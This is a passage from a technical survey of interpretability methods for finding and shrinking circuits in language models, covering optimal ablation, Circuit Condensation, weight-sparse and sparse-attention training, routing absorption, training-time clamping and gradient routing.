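Optimal ablation adds about 19,000 learned numbers in GPT-2 Small. Li and Janson limit the risk of learning these values by using the same constant for a node at every token position and for all its removed edges. A separate constant for every edge would require millions. Because the constants are the same on every prompt, they cannot supply the correct name in an IOI sentence, but they could still shift the model into a state where other components produce it. Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use, but think this unlikely on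 complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. IOI is a counterexample, since GPT-2 Small has Backup Name Mover Heads that take over when the usual ones are disabled.

To test the objection, Li and Janson trained constants for random circuits of 400 to 500 edges on IOI. The average divergence was 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by UGS. With corrupted activations instead of constants, the values were 4.26 and 0.19. Trained constants therefore improve even random circuits, but the circuits still fall far short of performing the task. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that constants could make any set of edges perform the task. A search could still pick edges and constants to suit each other, which this experiment didn't test because the edges were chosen at random.

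Scores under optimal ablation also need careful interpretation, because the constants are chosen to minimise the same divergence used to score the circuits. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuits had a divergence 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with activations from random prompts, but some improvement over both was guaranteed. The 32% improvement over corrupted activations is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Li and Janson point out that the manual IOI circuit looks nearly optimal for its size under their method. The best circuit of that size had a divergence only 29% lower, whereas with the other replacement values, even smaller circuits had divergences about 85% lower than the manual one. They attribute the larger gap to spoofing, but constants that compensate for whatever a circuit lacks would also narrow the gap under optimal ablation. Testing the same edges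 with corrupted activations would show how much they depend on the trained constants.

IBCircuit is the least exposed of the three because its noise has a fixed mean and variance, so the optimiser cannot shape it to carry a useful signal. Its remaining problem is rounding, which affects all soft masks.

S³martCirc's losses have two weaknesses. The discovery loss rewards the correct answer as well as agreement with the model, so a circuit can improve its score by being more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain. Removing the reward for correct answers sharply reduced performance on IOI. The classification loss can also influence which nodes stay in the circuit, because it rewards a node more the further its FI is from 1 in either direction, whether or not the node affects the answer. For example, a passthrough node with an FI of 0.01 receives a reward of up to 100.

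The removal test offers some protection, because removing a node that does nothing in the model cannot lower its accuracy. But removing a few nodes that the model needs for all text would also reduce accuracy to zero. In Qwen, removing 12 to 16 nodes reduced accuracy to zero on both tasks. Zheng and colleagues did not report how the model performed on unrelated text after the removal, which would show whether these nodes are specific to the task or needed for all text.

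## Training the model so that a smaller circuit is enough

The methods described so far do not change the model's weights. Ordinary training does not reward a model for using few connections, so a behaviour may depend on hundreds of edges. In that case, even a perfect search returns a large circuit. Another approach is to train the model further, or train a new one, so that fewer edges are enough. Training the weights gives the optimiser far more freedom than training a mask over fixed weights.

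### How Circuit Condensation works

In *Circuit Condensation*, Sai Adith Senthil Kumar retrains a finished model for one behaviour at a time. The graph is coarser than the ones described earlier. Each attention head has its own output, but all heads in a layer share one input, so GPT-2 Small has 2,041 candidate edges instead of 11,611 or 32,491. The search looks for an edge mask $z$ and adapter weights $\theta$ that solve

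$$\min_{z,\,\theta}\ \|z\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(z,\theta) \ge \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \qquad \rho(\theta) \le 1.05$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of edges kept, and acc is the accuracy on the task. The ratio $\rho$ compares the adapted model's perplexity on other text with the original model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, so a lower value means better predictions.

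The original weights stay fixed. The LoRA adapter corrects a weight matrix $W$ by adding a multiple of $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-16 correction, as used here, has only 24,576 trainable parameters. In the four models that Senthil Kumar checked, the whole adapter had 0.9–1.9% as many parameters as the model.

Starting with all edges present and an untrained adapter, the method repeats these steps:

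1. Score every remaining edge with EAP-IG, the gradient-averaging method from the section on ablation-based search.
2. Cut the 30% of edges with the lowest scores, so that they carry activations from the corrupted prompt.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps to bring the reduced model's output distribution closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence on clean prompts.
4. Test the result on 2,000 separate prompts. The reduced model and the adapted model with all its edges must both stay within 0.05 of the original accuracy. Perplexity on 320 prompts from other domains may rise by at most 5%.
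5. If the result passes, keep it and return to step 1. If it fails, restore the previous edges and adapter and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

The final circuit is the smallest one that passes. Ten successful cuts of 30% would reduce GPT-2 Small from 2,041 edges to about 58, which is also the median size of its circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

Step 3 uses the original model's output as the target rather than the correct answer, because training on correct answers would allow the adapter to relearn the task through whichever edges remain. Matching the output makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since the loss does not constrain how the model produces that output. Step 4 uses a strict test because accuracy tends to stay flat for many rounds and then collapse after a single cut. With a soft penalty, a smaller circuit could outweigh such a collapse during optimisation.

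### Results on 32 combinations of task and model

Senthil Kumar tested the method on four tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, induction and docstring completion) and eight models. The models were GPT-2 Small and seven models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. Each of the 32 combinations of task and model had three runs with different seeds. For every method, the comparison uses the smallest circuit whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the corresponding full model's accuracy.

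| Method with frozen weights | Average size relative to the condensed circuit | Combinations where the condensed circuit is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of edges | 103× | 32 of 32 |
| EAP | 18.4× | 31 of 32 |
| EAP-IG | 8.1× | 30 of 32 |
| Same loop without weight updates | 7.4× | 29 of 32 |

These are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few extreme ratios than ordinary averages are. The ordinary average for EAP-IG is 29.6, and one run reached 316. The reduction depends strongly on the task. Compared with EAP-IG, it was about 18-fold on IOI and induction, 5.1-fold on agreement and 2.7-fold on docstring completion.

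The two exceptions are on the weaker tasks. The condensed circuit had 1,877 edges on docstring completion in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 798 for the EAP-IG circuit. On agreement in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit had 453 edges and the EAP-IG circuit had 240. On these tasks, the limit on perplexity often stopped the loop while accuracy was still high. The method then returned a large circuit that met the constraints instead of a small one in a damaged model.

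The last row of the table isolates the effect of changing the weights by using the same ranking, cuts and stopping rule without ever training the adapter. Its circuits are hardly smaller than those of a plain EAP-IG search, so repeated re-ranking alone explains little of the reduction.

Training alone does not make circuits as small as condensing does. When Senthil Kumar fine-tuned an adapter on the correct answers and then ran EAP-IG, the circuits were about half the size of those in the original model but still 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones. Training the adapter to match the original output without cutting any edges left the importance scores spread over almost as many edges as before.

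Another method, closer to the learned masks discussed earlier, trains the mask and the adapter together in a single run, with a penalty on the number of edges. In 20 of the 32 combinations, none of the settings that Senthil Kumar tried produced a circuit that satisfied both constraints. But in five of the other 12, the circuit was smaller than the condensed one, and on IOI in GPT-2 Small it had 5 edges instead of 58. The loop is more reliable, but it does not find the smallest circuit that retraining can produce. The test probably understates how well joint training can work, because it covered at most 16 settings per combination and usually five.

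### Testing every subset

If a circuit is small enough, a researcher can test every subset of its edges. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, but the smallest frozen circuit of comparable accuracy had 68 edges and about $3 \times 10^{20}$ subsets, which is too many to test.

Nineteen of the 96 condensed circuits had 13 edges or fewer. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each and found that 11 were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset stayed within the accuracy tolerance. Seven of the remaining eight had one to three unnecessary edges. The last had 12 edges, although three were enough. According to the reported sizes, 17 of the 19 circuits come from the two Gemma models, where the perplexity limit rarely stopped the loop, and two come from Llama 3.2-3B. There is therefore almost no evidence about exact minimality outside Gemma.

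Removing edges in pairs showed that edges interact even in the smallest circuits. In each of the 48 circuits tested, removing at least one pair together had a different effect from the sum of removing each edge alone. In most of the strong interactions, removing both edges did less damage than that sum, as expected of an AND gate, where removing one edge already breaks the behaviour.

Most edges in the larger condensed circuits can still be removed one at a time with little loss of accuracy. Removing a single edge lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 for a median of 2.5% to 15% of edges, depending on the task. The median was 100% in circuits with at most eight edges and zero in frozen circuits of comparable accuracy.

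### The IOI circuit after condensation

The circuits found for IOI in GPT-2 Small can be compared with earlier work, because Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles to 26 heads by hand. The table gives medians over three seeds for the condensed circuit and a frozen EAP-IG circuit of equal accuracy (0.95).

| | Condensed | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 58 | 256 |
| Attention heads | 24 | 61 |
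| Heads with a known role | 17 | 25 |
| Heads without a known role | 7 | 36 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.056 | 0.50 |

The frozen circuit contains nearly the whole manual circuit, along with 36 heads that nobody has explained. The condensed circuit is much easier to read but omits nine of the 26 known heads. It keeps all three Name Mover Heads but drops three of the eight backups, which may receive low scores while the Name Mover Heads are intact. It also lacks the heads that pass on information about the preceding token. Senthil Kumar describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. A researcher who wants to disable the behaviour would also need to identify the missing backups.

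### Training with sparse weights from the start

Condensation starts from a finished model and changes it for one task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new, small transformers on Python code so that nearly all their weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. On a toy language task, models trained with the hard-concrete method of Louizos and colleagues predicted text slightly worse than models trained this way at every level of sparsity.

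The residual stream is made up of individual numbers called channels, and a neuron with few connections can read from or write to only a few of them. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. The candidate nodes and edges for a circuit are correspondingly small. A node is a single neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or a component's read from or write to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

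To find circuits, the group wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, for example whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They then learned a mask over the nodes of the trained model. Each node $i$ has a learnable number $\tau_i$ and stays in the circuit if $\tau_i$ is positive. The loss is

$$\text{task loss} + c \cdot \#\{i : \tau_i > 0\}$$

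where $c$ sets the price of a node. The group trained these numbers with a variant of the straight-through estimator described earlier. Removed nodes take their mean activation over the training data. The search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$ for the right answer. Afterwards, the group also rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores to correct its confidence, and they say that it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

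At any given task loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head near the end of the model uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the output.

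The group tested a circuit for nested lists by using it to predict failures. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the full, unpruned model works the same way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high score for the pruned circuit, because the prediction was about the full model on new inputs.

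When Gao and colleagues set more of a model's weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed, its circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions. However, they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use, because GPUs are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. They have not yet gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce models at the frontier of ability. A survey by Barez and colleagues lists unstable training as another limitation.

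Sparse weights also do not guarantee small circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing weights from an already trained image classifier made its circuits larger. Removing 70% of the weights by magnitude increased the size of one model's circuits by 3.75 percentage points. This does not contradict the result of Gao and colleagues, who set far more of the weights to zero and did so during training. It suggests that, for circuits to shrink, the model has to reorganise its computation around the missing weights, which may not happen when they are removed after training.

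### Sparse attention in an existing model

Researchers can also make an existing model sparser without first choosing a behaviour. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention. In this paper, an edge connects two tokens inside one head rather than two components.

In ordinary attention, every token gives at least a tiny weight to every earlier token. Draye and colleagues multiply each weight by a random gate $A_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1. The probability that token $i$ can read from token $j$ is

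$$P(A_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key that the head already computes. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, so the optimiser can reduce it by gradient descent. It does so under a constraint on the ordinary prediction loss, CE:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_\theta\ \left[\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(\text{CE} - \tau)\right]$$

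Here $A_\ell$ contains the gates in layer $\ell$ and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable loss. While the loss is below $\tau$, $\lambda$ falls and the optimiser closes more gates. When the loss exceeds $\tau$, $\lambda$ rises and the optimiser prioritises prediction again. Condensation undoes a step that breaks its limits, whereas this method adjusts $\lambda$ continuously.

The group retrained all of GPT-2's weights and used a LoRA adapter for the open model OLMo-7B. They let the loss rise from 3.48 to a target of 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, which are perplexity increases of about 2% and 4%. After training, only 0.22% of the attention edges in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo were active.

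Draye and colleagues then ranked components by activation patching and counted how many they needed to explain 90% of the logit difference. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. On a task where GPT-2 copies a letter from earlier in the text, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. Part of the reduction in edges follows directly from the training, because a closed gate passes no information and cannot belong to a circuit. The reduction in heads is a less direct result of the training, so it is more informative. For each model, the group reported whichever replacement value, zero or the mean, gave the smaller circuits, so the absolute sizes are optimistic for both kinds of model.

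One round of training is enough for every later analysis, whereas Condensation needs a new adapter for each behaviour. Senthil Kumar found that condensing one task did not make the circuits for the other three systematically easier to find.

### Whose circuit is it?

A condensed circuit runs on altered weights, so it might perform the task in a way that the original model never did. Senthil Kumar tested this with several comparisons to the original model. The circuits chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and their median KL divergence from it was 0.215. Their median divergence from the adapted model was 0.088, so they match the adapted model more closely than the original, which is the model a researcher set out to explain. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit was much closer to the original model than the frozen circuit was, but this is partly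 because the adapter was trained to minimise that same divergence.

Another check compares the condensed circuit's edges with those found by a frozen EAP-IG search of the original model. The circuit from the frozen search contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% expected for a random set of edges the same size as the condensed circuit. This shows that condensation did not move the behaviour to parts of the model that had been irrelevant. But the condensation loop also ranks edges with EAP-IG, starting from the unaltered model, so a large overlap was likely. The overlap also does not show what the edges carry once the weights have changed.

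The circuits could also predict the original model's mistakes. Senthil Kumar used the margin by which a circuit preferred its answer to rank prompts by how likely the original model was to get them wrong, and scored the rankings by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, with 0.5 as chance. The median was 0.894 for condensed circuits and 0.645 for frozen circuits with the same number of edges. Frozen circuits at their full size reached 0.981, but in four of the 11 cases the full-size circuit was the entire model. For a given number of edges, the condensed circuit usually predicted the original model's behaviour better.

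The hardest result to interpret comes from an experiment on the S-Inhibition Heads, whose output affects which name later heads avoid. If the manual account of IOI is right, swapping this output between two prompts should change the answer in a predictable way. It did in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the frozen circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit seems to use the known algorithm, but it follows the published account more closely than the model on which that account was based, perhaps because condensation removed other routes that the original model uses. Senthil Kumar cautions that differences in circuit size may affect this comparison.

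Adaptation also changed the models in other ways. With all edges present, their perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and in the worst case to 1.7 times its earlier value. Three of the four model families also did worse on harder versions of the IOI prompts, a decline that the loop's own test had not detected.

### Interpretable but unfaithful circuits

A model trained from scratch with sparse weights has no original model to misrepresent, but a circuit pruned from it can still misrepresent the sparse model. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit's nodes severely damages the model's performance on the task. However, they acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which the model must still work when each supposedly irrelevant activation takes any value it had during training, not just the mean.

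In 2026, a researcher repeated the work with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task: continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit achieved over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". Choosing which nodes to keep had evidently created a behaviour that the model did not have.

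Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model. In one, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name. In another test, the pruning prompts always mentioned a man and a woman, and the correct pronoun referred to the first person, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Many circuits did this, and they failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it cannot have been relying on this shortcut.

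Most of these experiments replaced the activations of removed nodes with zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their mean, as Gao and colleagues did. The researcher later suspected that using the mean would have been more faithful, so the failures may be less common in OpenAI's circuits. The failures also concern the pruning step, not sparse training itself, so a sparse model may be easier to understand even if this way of extracting its circuits is unreliable.

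*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* supports this distinction, although it is not a direct reply. A language model wrote a short description of when a given weight matters, and an automated test checked the description on new text from the whole training distribution. Between 17% and 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had descriptions that passed, compared with 5–9% in two dense models. The method avoids the problems above because it does not prune the model for a task. However, most weights in the sparse models had no description that passed, and a particular pruned circuit can be unfaithful even if the weights are interpretable.

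Condensation is less prone to the nonsense-task problem because it trains the adapter to copy the original model's output. If the original model cannot do a task, the adapter has no correct behaviour to copy. The pronoun shortcut is a greater concern because Condensation ranks edges, trains the adapter and tests the circuit on prompts from the same templates. A circuit that exploits a regularity in those templates would pass all three steps.

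Findings about a sparse model may also not hold for a dense one. In a preliminary attempt to connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. This suggests that the two models represent some information in corresponding ways, but it is not yet evidence that they share whole circuits.

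### Weights that adapt to arbitrary gates

Changing the weights creates another problem, because if they can adapt to almost any selection of connections, knowing which connections survive reveals little. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, studied this in a transformer with 31 million parameters, where small gates scaled each token's attention to earlier tokens. In one version the gates were trained with the model, and in the other they were random and fixed.

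After 50,000 steps of joint training, perplexity was 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with random gates, a difference of only 2.2%. Without gates, it was 37.32. When Aquino-Michaels froze the model and trained only the gates, perplexity was 37.29 with learned gates and 46.86 with random ones. During joint training, the weights had therefore compensated for random gates nearly as well as for learned ones, which Aquino-Michaels calls routing absorption.

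In the comparison with frozen weights, the gates reached a perplexity of 37.29. Even the best possible choice of 64 tokens out of 512 gave 46.00, so the gates cannot have been restricting attention that strictly. They may have learned to let nearly everything through. When a separate experiment enforced the 64-token limit, gates trained on the frozen model reached 48.83, close to the result of the best possible choice. This is clearer evidence that gates can learn a useful selection while the weights are frozen.

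Aquino-Michaels also allowed some attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B to change while training gates on all 28. Perplexity depended on the number of trainable layers as follows:

| Trainable layers | Learned gates | Random gates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

The learned gates hardly improved as more layers could adapt, while the random ones improved a great deal. Aquino-Michaels recommends always comparing learned gates with random ones. The experiments measured general text prediction, not circuits, but the concern applies to any method that trains weights and connections together.

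Condensation passes a version of this test. Senthil Kumar trained adapters on random sets of edges the same size as the condensed circuits, allowing up to 2,000 steps for the cut. None of the 32 random sets came within 0.05 of the condensed circuit's accuracy. For circuits of at most 16 edges, the median accuracy was 0.965 with the condensed edges and 0.001 with random ones. Replacing the heads that feed the output with others from the same layers also reduced 30 of 32 circuits to chance or below, so a small, briefly trained adapter evidently cannot make arbitrary edges perform the task.

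This control rules out complete absorption, but partial adaptation is still possible. The 5-edge IOI circuit from joint training can contain at most five heads, whereas the manual analysis found 26, so the adapter may have moved much of the computation into the few heads that remained. Draye and colleagues compute their gates from queries and keys that keep changing during training, so random gates with the same sparsity would be a useful control for their method too.

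### When to retrain, and what to check

Retraining is worthwhile when a researcher needs a circuit small enough to test exhaustively, or plans to analyse it many times. Condensation runs took a median of about three hours on one A100 GPU, ranging from 20 minutes for GPT-2 Small to 17.5 hours for Qwen3-4B. Sparse attention is better for studying many behaviours in one model. Training with sparse weights is appropriate for understanding a small model down to its individual weights, if the model doesn't need to be efficient.

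To learn how a particular deployed model works, it makes more sense to search that model with frozen weights first. A condensed circuit can then serve as a hypothesis about which edges matter most. Researchers can test it by removing those edges from the original model, without the adapter, and checking whether the behaviour fails there too. Senthil Kumar's removal tests, in which accuracy on IOI fell from 0.99 to 0.52, used the adapted models.

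The altered model and its circuit also need testing on prompts from new templates, especially prompts where the intended rule and a shortcut give different answers, as in the same-gender sentences. Agreement with the original model on these prompts is more informative than agreement on prompts like those used in training. A control with randomly chosen edges or gates, retrained for just as long, shows how much of the result depends on which edges or gates were selected.

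Finally, a circuit trained with one replacement value may not work with another. When Senthil Kumar used mean activations instead of corrupted ones, a 64-edge docstring circuit in Gemma 3-1B fell to zero accuracy, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Retraining alone doesn't explain this sensitivity, because circuits found without retraining the model are about as sensitive when they keep similarly few edges, but retraining makes such small circuits much more common.

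## Intervening while a network is learning

Condensation and sparse training change a network's weights to make its circuits smaller. Researchers also intervene during training to find out which components a network needs in order to learn a behaviour. Ablating a finished model cannot show this, because it reveals only which components the model uses now.

### Needed for learning or needed afterwards

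An invented network with three numbers shows how the two can differ. A component $u$ multiplies the sum of two signals, $v$ and $s$, and the result should be 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - u(v+s)\right)^2$$

Training starts with $u = 0$, $v = 0$ and $s = 1$, and a weak penalty pulls only $s$ towards zero. Gradient descent changes $u$ in proportion to $(1-u(v+s))(v+s)$, which starts at 1, and $v$ in proportion to $(1-u(v+s))\,u$, which starts at 0, so $u$ grows first. With a learning rate of 0.1, $u$ reaches 0.1 after one step and 0.19 after two, when $v$ is 0.009. As the penalty slowly shrinks $s$, $v$ grows to replace it, and training ends with $uv = 1$ and $s = 0$.

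The network needs the signal $s$ only while it is learning. Removing $s$ after training has no effect, but if $s$ is zero from the start, both gradients are zero and the network never learns.

An intervention during training is needed to show whether a component that is idle in a trained network once helped it learn. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training as well as the trained network, describes the selectivity of neurons (their tendency to respond mainly to one kind of input) as a remnant of early training. This selectivity may have helped the network learn, or it may always have been a side effect.

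### Clamping an induction circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced clamping, a method that holds chosen activations at chosen values from the start of training while the rest of the network learns. The idea comes from optogenetics, a technique for precisely controlling the activity of living neurons.

The induction circuit continues "A B … A" with "B". It needs attention heads in two layers. A previous token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "B" also records that "A" came before. An induction head in the second layer attends to a position with this record of "A" and copies the "B" there to the output.

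The training data were short sequences of handwritten characters and labels, such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the right answer is 0. The labels were redrawn from a set of five for each sequence, so the network could not memorise which label went with which character. With 50 characters, there were 78,400 training sequences. The network was a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks.

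In ordinary training, the network first reached a plateau where it chose between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues suspected that several parts of the circuit were holding each other back. A simplified version of their toy model shows how this works. Let the output be the product of three learned numbers, with a target of 1:

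$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of only 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are still small. Clamping $c$ at 1 raises the rate to 0.099, and clamping both $b$ and $c$ raises it to 0.9. With both clamped, the equation becomes $da/dt = 1-a$, so the distance to the target shrinks exponentially with no initial plateau. A smooth loss curve under a clamp therefore suggests that whatever is still learning has no interacting parts of its own.

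The group then clamped parts of the real circuit, leaving only one head active in the second layer:

| Clamp | Value imposed | How the rest learned |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of one previous token head | All attention on the preceding token | Plateau and sudden drop in loss, much as before |
| Whole previous-token step | Second-layer attention computed from the preceding tokens | Drop lasting 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000 |
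| Everything up to finding the right label | All the induction head's attention on the correct label | Smooth exponential decline |
| Copying the label | The head's attention scores for the two labels used as output logits | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Both of the values above | Close to exponential |

Singh and colleagues used these curves to separate three interacting parts: the previous-token step, matching the current character to its earlier occurrence, and copying the label. Earlier work had often proposed the first two but treated copying as easy.

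The separation also explained why some training sets delay the sudden drop. Adding characters slowed only the learning of matching, while adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. This is good support for treating the two as separate parts, because the group varied the data independently of the clamps.

### Why the clamps act on activations

Fixing the weights of a part gives misleading results, though it would be simpler than fixing its activations. Singh and colleagues trained several networks from different random seeds, then used their trained first layers, unchanged, in a new network. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same starting weights as the new one. Networks trained from different seeds write information in different directions of the residual stream, so a first layer from another network can work perfectly and still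 be hard for the second layer to read.

Their clamp for the previous-token step therefore needs two forward passes. For "A 0 B 1 A", the first pass runs the second layer on the shifted sequence "A A 0 B A" and stores the resulting attention pattern. The second pass runs it on the original sequence with the stored pattern. This makes the task slightly easier than usual, because the two kinds of information no longer share a residual stream.

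An alternative that needs less compute is to take checkpoints, saved copies of a network from an ordinary training run, and make one part work perfectly in each. When the group tried this, the loss dropped suddenly whichever part they chose, so the test did not distinguish copying from the other parts. In an ordinary run, the copying part learns from gradients that depend on the unfinished matching part, and making the matching part work perfectly afterwards does not change what the copying part had learned by then.

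Clamping a part to its ideal behaviour during training is the counterpart of denoising. It shows which parts delay learning, but not whether the network could have learned the task without them. To test that, Singh and colleagues trained networks with all but one of the eight second-layer heads ablated throughout, keeping a different head each time. Every network learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the full network.

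In the normally trained network, one head scored about 98% by itself, and the other seven together scored about the same. The network relied on this head more than on any other, but could have learned the task without it. The extra heads mainly made learning faster, a mild form of scaffolding that ablation after training would not reveal.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

A year earlier, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, had intervened on a pattern that many heads share. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. During training, some of its heads come to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The group added a penalty for this to the usual loss:

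$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$ in any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it.

In ordinary training the pattern appears abruptly, and the model's grammar improves soon afterwards. The group measured grammar with BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers the correct sentence in each pair. Guessing scores 0.5. GLUE is a set of general language tasks. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

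| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. Their results support a weaker claim, since the model still did much better than guessing on BLiMP when the pattern was suppressed. They acknowledge that the model eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar.

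The suppressed model also lacked the pattern when it was tested, so its lower score could mean that the pattern helps the model learn grammar, that the model uses the pattern to judge sentences, or both. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by letting the pattern form and suppressing it only later in training, or by removing it from the ordinary model after training.

Suppressing the pattern for a limited time does show that timing matters. During suppression, there was a separate sudden drop in the loss at around 6,000 steps, which the group attributes to a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty before this drop let the pattern form earlier and more strongly than usual. It also gave the slightly lower loss in the last row of the table, though this advantage faded with longer training. Lifting the penalty during the drop produced the worst models. When it was lifted later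 still, the pattern never appeared abruptly as it usually does.

A penalty is also less precise than a clamp. It changes the gradients of all the weights that influence attention, so side effects may cause some of the damage. Promoting the pattern left BLiMP scores unchanged but made the model considerably worse at everything else, which suggests that such side effects occur.

### Gradient routing

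Clamping and suppression change what a network computes during training. Gradient routing leaves the computation alone and changes only which weights learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, implement it with the stop-gradient operator sg, which also appears in the straight-through estimator. For an activation $h$ and a mask value $m$ that depends on the training example,

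$$\tilde{h} = m\,h + (1-m)\,\text{sg}(h)$$

The value of $\tilde{h}$ is always $h$, so the prediction stays the same for any $m$. The gradient back through $h$ is multiplied by $m$. If $m$ is 0, the component still contributes to the prediction, but the example does not update it through this path.

In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, and added a penalty to keep the numbers small. A separate decoder given only the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5–9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation is not easy to get, since a network the group trained on only one set of digits could also reconstruct the other set quite well.

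Routing can also gather related material that nobody labelled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues restricted training on the word "California" to one channel of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, the output tokens most closely aligned with that channel included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. It is unrelated to the routing absorption described earlier, where weights adapt to arbitrary gates.

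Absorption makes the method useful for removing a capability. The group added extra neurons to a small model, routed selected words from stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of these stories were labelled, this method removed the capability better than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data.

Unlike circuit discovery, gradient routing lets researchers choose where a capability forms. It does not show where the capability would have formed without their intervention. Models trained this way could still be useful for testing circuit-finding methods, because researchers know in advance where at least part of the mechanism should be.

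### Circuits that move during training

A circuit describes a network at only one moment in training if the components behind the behaviour change later. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, a family of language models with 154 published checkpoints each. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for four tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

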